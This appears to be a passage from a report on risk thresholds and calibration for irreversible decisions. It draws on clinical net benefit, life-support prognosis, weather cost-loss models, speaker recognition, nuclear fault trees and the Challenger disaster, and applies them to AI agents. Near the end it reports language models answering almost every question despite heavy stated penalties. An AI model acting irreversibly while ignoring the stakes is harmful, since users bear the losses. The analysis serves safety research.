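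This formula doesn't require a separate number for the harm of a missed cancer, because the threshold already implies how the harms are weighed. A doctor who treats at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, suggest how a clinician might express a threshold of 20%: "I would not do more than five biopsies to find one cancer".

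A model is useful only if it beats the policies of treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. If 120 of the 1,000 patients are sick, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.12 − 0.88 × 1/9, or 0.022, so the model is better than either policy. A decision curve plots the net benefit of the model and both policies across a range of thresholds.

Medical thresholds are often low because missing a disease is usually worse than treating a healthy person. Thresholds for irreversible actions are usually high, which makes the penalty for a wrong action much larger. In the thousand-decision example, the agent took ten irreversible actions and got about eight right. If a right action gains 200 and a wrong one loses 10,000, each wrong action cancels 50 right ones. The net benefit is (8 − 2 × 50)/10, or −9.2 per decision, whereas abstaining would have scored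 zero.

### When the Brier score picks the wrong test

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared the two measures in scenarios where they expected the Brier score to fail. In the main scenario, cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is fairly harmless, so a risk threshold of about 5% for operating is reasonable. One test is highly specific. It clears 95% of patients without spread but detects only half of those with it. Another is highly sensitive, detecting 95% of patients with spread but clearing only half of those without it. The comparison also includes two risk models miscalibrated in opposite directions.

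| Basis for removing the nodes | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Never remove them | 0.200 | 0 |
| Always remove them | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 |

The Brier score ranks the specific test first, though that test misses 100 of the 200 cancers in every 1,000 patients and the sensitive test misses ten. It also ranks never operating above always operating, and the model that underestimates risk above the one that overestimates it. Net benefit reverses all of these rankings. The Brier scores for the tests treat a positive result as a 100% probability of cancer and a negative result as 0%. Using the true frequency of cancer after each result instead narrows the gap, but the specific test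 still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test.

Another of their scenarios is closer to an agent's irreversible actions. Here 70% of patients have the disease, but unnecessary treatment is so harmful that patients should be treated only if their probability of disease is at least 80%. One test detects 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy patients, while another detects 80% and clears 90%. The first has the better Brier score (0.109 against 0.121, where lower is better), but the second has the higher net benefit (0.44 against 0.39), because each unnecessary treatment cancels the benefit of four necessary ones.

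Assel and colleagues chose scenarios that would expose the problem, so their results don't show how often the Brier score misleads doctors in practice. They do cite a study of Zika infection in which a test that detected 81% of cases had a much worse Brier score than one that detected 29%. The right choice also depends on the threshold. In the lymph node example, the two tests tie at a threshold of 20%, and the specific test is better above that. The Brier score combines performance across all thresholds, but a surgeon with a 5% threshold needs to know which test is better at 5%.

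### How miscalibration makes a model harmful

Net benefit depends on calibration as well as on how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, makes the connection explicit by rewriting the formula. If *s* is the share of patients whom the model flags for treatment, and *r* is the share of those flagged who are sick, then

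NB = s(r − t)/(1 − t).

A model therefore beats treating no one exactly when *r* is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone exactly when the share of unflagged patients who are sick is below the threshold. In the example with 120 sick patients, 28.6% of the flagged patients are sick, as are 5.6% of the rest. The first figure is above the 10% threshold and the second is below it, so the model beats both alternatives.

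For an agent with a threshold of 99%, the first check is whether more than 99% of the actions it takes are right. This check is much weaker than a test of calibration. An agent that states 99.95% confidence each time and is right 99.2% of the time would pass, even though it makes 16 times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies.

Van Calster and Vickers simulated groups of 500,000 patients and distorted correct risk estimates to test the effect of miscalibration. Every distortion lowered net benefit, and some made the model harmful, meaning worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Models that overestimated risk could be worse than treating no one when the threshold was above the overall frequency of disease, and models that underestimated risk could be worse than treating everyone when the threshold was below that frequency. Estimates that were too extreme could do both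 kinds of harm, but estimates that were too close to the average never made a model harmful. Miscalibration did less damage when the model was better at separating sick patients from healthy ones.

This suggests that overconfidence is more dangerous than timidity, at least when models are measured against these simple policies. The more timid a model is, the closer its decisions come to those of whichever policy suits the threshold, so its user loses only the extra benefit a better model would have provided.

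Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes in case they still contain tumour, but the operation does no good if the tissue is benign. The researchers built a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where benign tissue was about half as common. The model's estimates were too extreme. A surgeon whose threshold for skipping the operation was anywhere from a 65% to a 90% chance of benign tissue would have done better to ignore the model and operate on everyone. Recalibrating the model removed the harm, though the researchers recalibrated it and measured the result on the same Indiana patients.

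Ranking patients better by risk doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, Sunnybrook and PCPT. Sunnybrook ranked men by risk more accurately, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 against 0.61. But it underestimated risk at some thresholds below the 41% frequency of cancer, and Van Calster and Vickers report that using it at those thresholds was worse than biopsying every man.

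### Scores that cover many thresholds

A hospital may use the same prediction for several decisions, so researchers have tried to combine the Brier score, which covers all thresholds, with net benefit, which accounts for harm. The simplest approach is the weighted Brier score, which gives more weight to the thresholds doctors use, whereas the ordinary score weights all thresholds equally.

The lymph node example shows the effect. For a test that only says yes or no, the weighted score is

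2 × [m × (share of false positives) + (1 − m) × (share of missed cases)],

where *m* is the average threshold under the chosen weights and both shares are of all patients. Equal weights have an average of 50%, which gives the ordinary scores of 0.41 for the sensitive test and 0.14 for the specific one. With weights that average 10%, the scores become 0.098 and 0.188, so the sensitive test wins. Much of the criticism from Assel and colleagues is therefore about the equal weights, and changing them can meet it.

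Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, add an adjustment for how common the disease is. Developers often train medical models on data with a far higher share of sick patients than a clinic sees. If half the patients in the training data are sick but only 2% of those in the clinic are, a calibrated prediction of 80% in the training data should fall to about 7.5% in the clinic, below a treatment threshold of 10%. The share of sick patients in the clinic is often not known exactly, so their score averages a cost-weighted loss over a plausible range, which produces a variant of the logarithmic score. The adjustment assumes that sick patients look the same in both places and that healthy patients do too, so it would fail if, for example, the clinic saw milder cases.

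Flores and colleagues also argue that if the harm of each kind of error and the frequency of disease are known within limits, a model may need to be calibrated only over the corresponding range of thresholds. This is easier to achieve, but an agent's range for irreversible actions may be as narrow as 99% to 99.9%, where data are scarcest.

Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, point out that averaging net benefit by taking the area under a decision curve treats every successful treatment as equally valuable. They imagine two groups of patients who might take a preventive drug. In the first group, the drug can do little good or harm, and the threshold is 10%. The second group consists of frail patients who could gain or lose a great deal, and their threshold is 11%. An average that weights these thresholds equally gives a trivial choice the same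 importance as a life-or-death one.

A confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of the possible loss *L* to the possible gain *G*. An agent might need 90% confidence both to archive an email and to delete a database, if the possible gain and loss are both 10,000 times larger for the database. A score based only on thresholds would treat these decisions the same, so stakes-weighted calibration also needs the size of the loss.

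The continuous net benefit includes that size. It adds up

ω(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)]

over all thresholds, where *TP(t)* and *FP(t)* are now shares of all patients. The weight ω(t) is GL/(G + L) for the decision with threshold *t*, and it is large only when both the possible gain and the possible loss are large. (In the earlier database example, the same quantity was the highest price at which checking could be worthwhile.) Multiplying out gives *G* times the true positives minus *L* times the false positives, which is the total payoff relative to treating no one. Someone still has to estimate *G* and *L* for each decision, and avoiding that work was one of the attractions of net benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues present their measure as a complement to decision curves and do not suggest replacing them.

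### Where net benefit can mislead

Patients with the same disease can have different thresholds for treatment. Someone with liver disease may need a higher risk of a heart attack before statins are worth taking, and some people dislike taking drugs. Supporters of decision curves reply that if one model is better at every plausible threshold, nobody needs to know each patient's preference. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note that this assumes the model works equally well for patients with different thresholds. A model might be accurate overall but overconfident about frail patients, who also have the most to lose. The curve would hide this, just as average calibration can hide an agent's overconfidence about irreversible actions. Separate curves for each group would show the difference, if there are enough patients in each.

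Analysts can also choose a range of thresholds that makes their model look better than it is. In one of Hoessly's examples, a model uses only age and blood pressure to predict outcomes for seriously ill hospital patients. At thresholds between about 10% and 23%, it does worse than treating everyone, but from there to about 62% it beats both treating everyone and treating no one. A plot that started at 25% would make it look reliably useful. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the range before they see the results and justifying it by the treatment's harms. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't tied to real harms and benefits.

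Like any score computed at a single threshold, net benefit reveals little about calibration elsewhere. This is harmless when the predictions are used for a single decision with a known threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if higher scores mean higher risk, a model's net benefit is the highest that recalibration can achieve if and only if the model is calibrated at that threshold. Anyone who might use the predictions for something else should also check a calibration curve.

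A high threshold also means that a few errors can decide the result. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 99% takes 200 irreversible actions. If one of them is wrong, the net benefit is (199 − 99)/200, or 0.5. With two errors it is zero, and with three it is −0.5. An agent that is right exactly 99% of the time could easily get any of these results by chance.

### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

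Few medical decisions are as irreversible as withdrawing life support. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may restart a patient's heart, but the patient may remain in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. Most of those who later die from the brain injury do so after doctors predict death or severe disability and withdraw life support.

The current European guideline, Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, is stricter about tests that predict a poor outcome than about tests that predict a good one, because errors in predicting a poor outcome do more harm. A wrongly pessimistic prediction can lead to the death of someone who would have recovered. Tests for a poor outcome must therefore have a very low false positive rate, which means that they wrongly predict a poor outcome for very few of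 the patients who would recover.

Under the guideline, doctors should wait at least 72 hours before reaching a conclusion and rule out lingering sedation, which can make a patient look worse. They should predict a poor outcome only if at least two signs agree, such as absent pupil and corneal reflexes, severely abnormal brain activity, or extensive injury on a scan. They should also separate the prognosis from the decision to withdraw treatment, which should take into account the patient's wishes and other illnesses. The harm of a wrong decision can then affect how sure doctors must be before withdrawing treatment without changing their estimate of the patient's chances.

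There is no agreed limit for the false positive rate. Nolan and colleagues cite a survey of 640 healthcare providers in which 51% would accept no more than 0.1%. Two studies of the previous version of the European rule, which also required two signs, found no false positives, but their 95% confidence intervals ran up to 1.2% and 3.4%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, researchers would need to follow roughly 3,000 patients who recovered and find no false positives among them.

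A false positive rate also differs from the chance that a particular prediction is wrong. Suppose a third of patients would recover, and a rule detects 40% of the poor outcomes with a false positive rate of 1.2%. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly predict about 267 poor outcomes and wrongly predict four. About one prediction in 68 would be wrong, so *p* would be 98.5%.

These figures may also be too favourable, because the prediction can cause the outcome. Imagine 1,000 comatose patients, of whom 300 would recover with continued treatment. A test predicts a poor outcome for 30 of those 300 and for 400 of the other 700. Its false positive rate is 10%, and 93% of its pessimistic predictions are right. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 430 patients, they all die, and the hospital records 430 correct predictions and no false positives.

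More generally, if *q* is the true frequency of a poor outcome among the patients with a pessimistic prediction, and doctors withdraw treatment from a share *w* of them at random, the recorded frequency is

w + (1 − w)q.

With *q* at 93% and *w* at 80%, the recorded figure is 98.6%. Recalibrating the test on these records would raise its stated confidence and lead doctors to withdraw treatment from more people who could recover. When an agent abstains, the usual problem is that nobody learns whether acting would have been right. A self-fulfilling prediction is harder to notice than a missing outcome because the outcome is on record and appears to confirm the decision.

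Nolan and colleagues cite a review in which 64 of 73 studies were at risk of this bias. One solution is to hide the test results from the doctors who treat the patient, which researchers have done with some blood tests. But hiding the results of a bedside examination is almost impossible, and hiding a brain scan would be unethical because the scan might show something treatable. Another solution is to study places where doctors don't withdraw treatment. One of the two studies of the European rule took place in such a setting in South Korea. It had the wider confidence interval, but its result is better evidence that the rule's success isn't due to withdrawal of treatment.

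Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose after three days and had no treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, which included moderate disability. Of the 29 patients in this group whose pupil and corneal reflexes were tested in the first week, five had neither reflex, a false positive rate of 17% for predicting a poor outcome. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a review from the same year, gives this rate as 0% in most studies when doctors test at 72 hours or later.

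Waiting and combining signs made the predictions much safer. By the latest test within 14 days, only one of the 33 patients with good outcomes still lacked the reflexes, and none had two or more unfavourable signs. But even if the real false positive rate were 9%, a group this small would show no errors about one time in 20. The treating doctors also knew the test results, and the study left out patients whose treatment had ended early. Goetze and colleagues found that the excluded patients' signs were at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes, which is reassuring but can't show what would have happened to them if treatment had continued.

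The drop from five false alarms to one shows why it can be worth waiting an extra week when the alternative is irreversible. Waiting also does harm, since it can prolong futile treatment and the family's uncertainty. But doctors who continue treatment can usually reconsider later, with better evidence.

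## What have weather forecasting and engineering learned about rare, costly failures?

Forecasts don't change the weather, so meteorologists can check them against what happens, whereas ending a patient's life support makes it impossible to learn whether the prognosis was right. Meteorologists have used their long records of forecasts and outcomes to work out what a forecast is worth to people with different stakes. Safety engineers often have no such record, because they must estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened.

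### When to protect against bad weather

In the cost-loss model, which is about a century old, a user can pay to protect against bad weather or risk a larger loss. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) states that the user should protect when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. If gritting a road costs a tenth as much as the accidents that ice would cause, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%.

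This is the now-or-never threshold again, although the meteorologists' "loss" is the damage, not *L*. *L* is the cost of protection, which is wasted if the weather is fine. *G* is the damage minus that cost, which protection saves if the weather is bad. *L* and *G* add up to the damage, so cost divided by damage equals L/(L + G).

Most real thresholds seem to be low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists published cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. He measures a forecast's value to each user as a share of the saving from perfect foresight. A value of zero means the user would do equally well by always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper.

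Suppose damaging frost occurs on 2% of days. A yes-or-no forecast predicts 70% of the frosts and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other days. Protection costs 1 unit.

| Average expense per day | Damage of 50 (threshold 2%) | Damage of 2 (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Following the forecast | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Value of the forecast | 0.60 | −4.2 |

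The same forecast more than halves the first user's expenses and triples the second's. A probability forecast can serve both, because each can apply their own threshold. Forecasters get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, for unusually warm weather a day ahead, a single forecast had value only for users with thresholds between about 6% and 56%, while an ensemble had value between 1% and 71%. Users with thresholds as low as the orchards' would have gained nothing from the single forecast.

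An average over users can hide how valuable a forecast is to some of them. Richardson shows that if users' thresholds for acting are spread evenly, their average value equals the Brier skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on always stating the base rate. For forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, made five days ahead, the skill score was only 0.06, but the value was close to 0.6 for some users with low thresholds. Palmer and Richardson still recommend an average of this kind, extended over all amounts of rain, as perhaps the simplest single measure of a forecasting system. That is reasonable for a weather service with every kind of user, but it is of little help to an orchard owner, who needs to know the forecast's value at their own threshold.

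Extreme thresholds also require finer probabilities. An ensemble of 50 runs can't produce a probability between zero and 2%. Richardson found that going beyond 30 to 50 runs barely improves the Brier skill score. He also found that for an event with a frequency of 1%, users with low thresholds could benefit from several hundred runs. For the same reason, a developer who estimates an agent's confidence by running it 50 times can't tell 99% from 99.9%.

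### Similar forecasts, different decisions

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tests whether standard measures of forecast quality show which model leads to better decisions. It compares the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine learning model trained on past weather, using forecasts for 2021. Simulated decision-makers took whichever action had the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. In one task they chose whether to protect crops from frost, and in another whether to protect people from heat. In the third, a wind power company chose how much electricity to promise and paid a penalty for any shortfall.

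For each decision, Raeth and Ludwig recorded the actual cost and the cost gap, which is the absolute difference between the actual cost and the cost the forecast had implied. They use the cost gap to measure decision calibration.

On standard measures, the two models' temperature forecasts were about equally good 15 days ahead, but in the frost task the better model depended on the crop. For hardy crops that die only in severe cold, the machine learning model had a cost gap up to 19% smaller and led to costs up to 15% lower. For crops that suffer in mild cold, its gap was up to 15% larger and its costs up to 11% higher. In the heat task, its ten-day forecasts had a gap up to 18% smaller and led to costs up to 9% lower when the danger began at a high temperature. The models differed little in the wind task. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the decision about how much power to promise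 depends on the whole range of wind speeds, which makes overall accuracy a good guide.

The actual costs are better evidence here than the gaps between expected and actual costs. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap for each forecast before averaging, so even perfect calibration doesn't bring the average to zero. If a forecast correctly implies a 30% chance of losing 10, the expected cost is 3 and the actual cost is 0 or 10, so the average gap is 4.2. The measure therefore also reflects how uncertain the forecasts are. Raeth and Ludwig invented the costs because they found no published ones, and they judged each model against a different weather record. Their results show that rankings can change with the task, but not how often this would happen to real farmers.

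### Checking calibration at the extremes

A forecast of a quantity such as temperature gives a probability to every possible value. To check its calibration, analysts note the percentile of the forecast where each outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the distribution. Another form of the forecaster's dilemma arises if analysts check only the hottest days. Even a perfect forecaster would then look bad, because those outcomes tend to fall near the top of their forecast distributions.

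In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022), Allen, Bhend and colleagues solve the problem by restricting the forecast as well. For days above 25°C, they keep only the part of each forecast above 25°C, rescale it so that its probabilities add up to one, and check where the outcome fell within it. This tests how well the forecasts predict how hot those days get, while a standard reliability diagram tests the stated chance of exceeding 25°C. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) includes both requirements in its definition of calibration for extremes.

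Allen and colleagues applied these checks to summer temperatures at 149 Swiss weather stations. A statistical correction reduced the error of the weather service's forecasts by about 15% and made them reasonably well calibrated overall. But the weighted check showed that the corrected forecasts still overstated both the chance and the severity of temperatures above 25°C.

The weighted scores also had a weakness, because forecasters can score well on very rare events by almost never predicting them. Forecasts based only on recent average conditions got the best score for the most dangerous level of heat, even though their overall error was more than twice that of the corrected forecasts. That level occurred in 0.04% of cases, about 60 out of 150,000.

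The choice of score also explains why researchers have disagreed about whether AI models can forecast record-breaking weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based model with three AI models on the same records from 2022. The table converts the paper's error rates for the physics-based model and Aurora, one of the AI models, into counts.

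| For every 100 heat records that occurred | Physics-based model | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Records forecast correctly | 53 | 27 |
| Records missed | 47 | 73 |
| False alarms | 99 | 11 |

The physics-based model usually did better when the researchers scored only cases where a record occurred, a method that ignores false alarms. At longer range, Aurora generally did better under a score that emphasized extremes and was consistent, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts of the average. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) introduced that score, partly because scoring only selected cases encourages forecasters to cheat.

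Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. They also warn that the weighted score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, whereas many users need misses to be penalised more heavily.

For every 100 records, acting on the physics-based model instead of Aurora means protecting 114 more times and catching 26 more records. Under the cost-loss model, this is worthwhile if protection costs less than about 23% of the damage. Someone with a threshold like the orchard's should therefore follow the physics-based model, while someone who needs more than a 23% chance before acting should prefer Aurora.

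Newer AI systems produce ensembles instead of single forecasts, and these ensembles miss fewer extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in a physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble reduced its figure to between 9% and 16%, so the uncorrected ensemble apparently contained much of the necessary information but was overconfident.

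### Operating points in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition systems judge whether two recordings contain the same voice. A miss rejects the right person and a false alarm accepts the wrong one. NIST, the US standards institute, scores systems with a detection cost function:

(cost of a miss) × P × (miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − P) × (false alarm rate),

where P is the assumed share of comparisons in which the voices match. The costs and P fix an operating point, meaning one particular threshold at which the system has to perform. For a 2020 challenge, NIST set both costs to 1 and P to 5%. A system with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% would then score 0.0145, against 0.05 for rejecting everyone. False alarms would account for two-thirds of the score, because 95% of the comparisons are between different people.

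*ASVspoof 5* (2024), which describes a challenge on detecting faked speech, computes this score in two ways. The minimum cost is the cost at the best possible threshold, which organisers can find only once they know the answers. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed in advance, assuming the system's scores are calibrated. The difference between the two is the harm done by miscalibration at that operating point. An agent has to act before it knows the answer, so its actual cost is the one that matters.

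NIST required systems in its 2024 evaluation to report a log-likelihood ratio so that users could choose their own thresholds. The ratio expresses how much more likely the recordings would be if the voices matched than if they didn't. Users can combine it with their own costs and estimate of P. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cost parameters changed that year. A system with well-calibrated ratios could adapt to such a change by moving its threshold, without retraining.

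Good calibration at every threshold is hard to achieve, however, and focusing on one operating point can harm the others. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and Doddington, 2013) studied two strict operating points, where the evidence had to favour a match by about 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. If matches and non-matches were equally common, these would be action thresholds of 99% and 99.9%. Brümmer and Doddington calibrated a system with proper scores from the Beta family that gave extra weight to high thresholds. These scores led to lower losses at the strict operating points than the usual logarithmic score, but worse calibration at lower thresholds.

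The trade-off arose because their correction could only multiply every score by one number and add another. A straight line can't fit a curved relationship everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits best. Brümmer and Doddington also tried a flexible curve that only had to keep the scores in the same order, and it performed about as well at the strict operating points as the best weighted version. With enough data, a more flexible correction may avoid some of the trade-off. They trained on about 120 million scores, and warn that focusing on high thresholds may not help with a small training set. One scoring rule that put more weight on both extremes did very badly because it was vulnerable to outliers.

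Training weather forecasts to do better on extremes can make them worse overall. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), Wessel, Ferro and colleagues fitted corrections to British wind forecasts using a proper score that covered only speeds above the local 90th percentile. Forecasts of those speeds improved by about 1.3%, but in one version the overall score worsened by 3.6%. Mixing in some of the ordinary score kept nearly all of the improvement and limited the overall worsening to 1.6%. The method helped reliably only when they pooled data from enough weather stations.

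Their results also show the risk of training on an improper score. Weighting each error by the observed wind speed improved the score on the windiest days by 26%. But the resulting model overpredicted strong winds by a wide margin, and its Brier score for whether strong winds would occur was 18% worse.

### Building a probability from parts

Nuclear engineers can't wait for several meltdowns to learn how likely one is, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of an accident from the rates of smaller failures that are common enough to count. A team led by Norman Rasmussen completed an early landmark of this method, the Reactor Safety Study, for the US nuclear regulator in 1975.

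Analysts start with an event that could begin an accident, such as a power cut. They draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree then traces each system's failure back to causes such as a pump that won't start or an operator who misreads a dial. The probabilities of these faults roughly add if any one of them is enough to disable the system, and multiply if the faults are independent and must all happen at once.

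Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If their failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. Now suppose a tenth of each generator's failures have a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, that disables both. The plant then loses all power about once in 9,300 years, or 11 times as often. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and leaving them out can make an estimate far too optimistic even if the data on every part are accurate.

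The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, reviewers supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The following year, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The US regulator now also studies near misses and estimates the chance that each would have led to core damage, because a near miss with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is evidence about risk even if no core melts.

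The international standard IEC 61508 bases the required reliability of electronic safety systems on the consequences of failure. Suppose a chemical process would cause an explosion once every ten years without protection, and the company will tolerate only one every 50,000 years because of how many people it could kill. The emergency shutdown system may then fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it has to act, which corresponds to safety integrity level 3.

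| Safety integrity level | Permitted average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

These limits are for systems that act only occasionally. Those that work continuously have limits on dangerous failures per hour.

The standard treats software differently from hardware. Hardware parts wear out at random, at rates that engineers can measure on similar parts. A software fault is a design mistake that produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return. For software, the standard therefore prescribes design, review and testing methods that get stricter at higher levels, and doesn't require a calculated failure rate. Software can meet level 3 without anyone having measured that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

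### The Challenger estimates

A required failure rate is a target, but people can easily mistake it for an estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman described a similar confusion at NASA after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In an appendix to the official report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

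The best evidence available favoured the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was necessarily very close to one. They used the high stakes as evidence about *p*, although the stakes were only a good reason to demand a lower risk and did not show that NASA had achieved it.

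The space shuttle's record seemed reassuring before NASA lost Challenger, because all 24 earlier flights had returned safely. But even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there would be a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also an average, and Challenger took off in unusual cold. Cold stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Each joint had a backup O-ring, but the cold was a common cause of failure because it affected both. Before the launch, managers had compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage. Selecting flights by their outcome hid the danger, because the damaged flights alone showed no clear pattern. The official report added the undamaged flights. There had been damage on all four flights with joints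 at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or warmer.

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data available before the Challenger launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F (−1°C), and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F (16°C). The first figure is uncertain because no earlier joint had been colder than 53°F (12°C) at launch, but that lack of experience was itself a reason to wait. An accurate average for all flights would have badly understated the risk that morning.

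### What carries over to software agents

All these fields make up for scarce data by using data from similar cases. Wessel and colleagues pooled stations with similar winds. Brümmer and Doddington got their 120 million scores from about 2,000 speakers, because one recording can be used in many comparisons. Nuclear engineers use failure rates from the same kind of valve in other plants. An agent's developers could pool deletions across many users, but a deletion with a tested backup is a different kind of case from one without, even if the commands are identical.

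Software also changes faster than valves do. A valve's record is good evidence about next year's valve if the factory still makes it the same way, but a new language model may fail where the old one did not. Weather services have a milder version of this problem when they upgrade a forecasting model, so they run the new model on past weather. Developers could similarly save the circumstances of past decisions, have people establish the right answers, and test each new version on them. This would work best for single decisions, because on a long task a new version may act differently at the first step and never reach the recorded situations.

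People's responses to an agent can change how often it fails, whereas the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. Users hand over riskier tasks as they come to trust an agent, and attackers look for inputs on which it fails. A failure rate measured last year may therefore be too low now, even if it was based on many decisions.

Fault trees still help when the numbers are rough. Suppose an agent picks the wrong database in one deletion in 50, a second model overlooks one such mistake in ten, and one backup in 100 won't restore. If these failures are independent, one deletion in 50,000 destroys data for good. If the second model is a copy of the first and overlooks half of its mistakes, the figure rises to one in 10,000. If one mistaken command in five also erases the backup, it rises again, to about one in 500. Both increases come from common causes, which a developer could find by asking what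 the safeguards share, without measuring any rare event.

Studying near misses also carries over to agents, provided that someone records every blocked deletion and every restored backup. So do fixing the operating point before a test and keeping the evidence that a failure will happen separate from the harm it would do. These practices still work when the agent changes from year to year, but the numbers they produce have to be updated after each change.

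When nobody can establish an agent's failure rate, IEC 61508's approach to software suggests setting requirements for how people build and deploy the agent. The most useful requirement may be a backup that the agent has no permission to alter. Engineers can then undo a wrong deletion, so safety depends less on the agent's confidence and more on whether the backup works, which they can test every night.

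## Do current AI agents become more careful when the stakes rise?

Engineers can worry less about an agent's confidence when they have a protected backup, but a backup can't undo a completed payment or a published message. Avoiding harm from such actions depends heavily on whether the agent becomes more careful. As the possible loss grows, the agent's stated probability should stay the same, but its threshold for acting should rise, so it should abstain more often.

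When models answer questions, they often don't become more careful as the stakes rise. When a test describes a concrete action, such as deleting a file, most models do hold back more if the action is irreversible. But how much they hold back depends on the model, the wording of the request, and even what a user told the agent during an unrelated task.

### Questions with a stated penalty

The simplest tests state the stakes in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, and very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. *G* is 1 and *L* is the penalty, so the confidence threshold for answering ranges from 9% to 99%.

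The models' stated confidence rightly stayed almost the same as the penalty rose, but they also kept answering almost every question. On HLE, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%. Even if that figure were accurate, answering with a penalty of 100 would lose an average of 10.1 points per question. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

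Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule themselves, declining on a model's behalf whenever its stated confidence was too low. The table shows average HLE scores for penalties of 10 or more, scaled so that scores under different penalties are comparable.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
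| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
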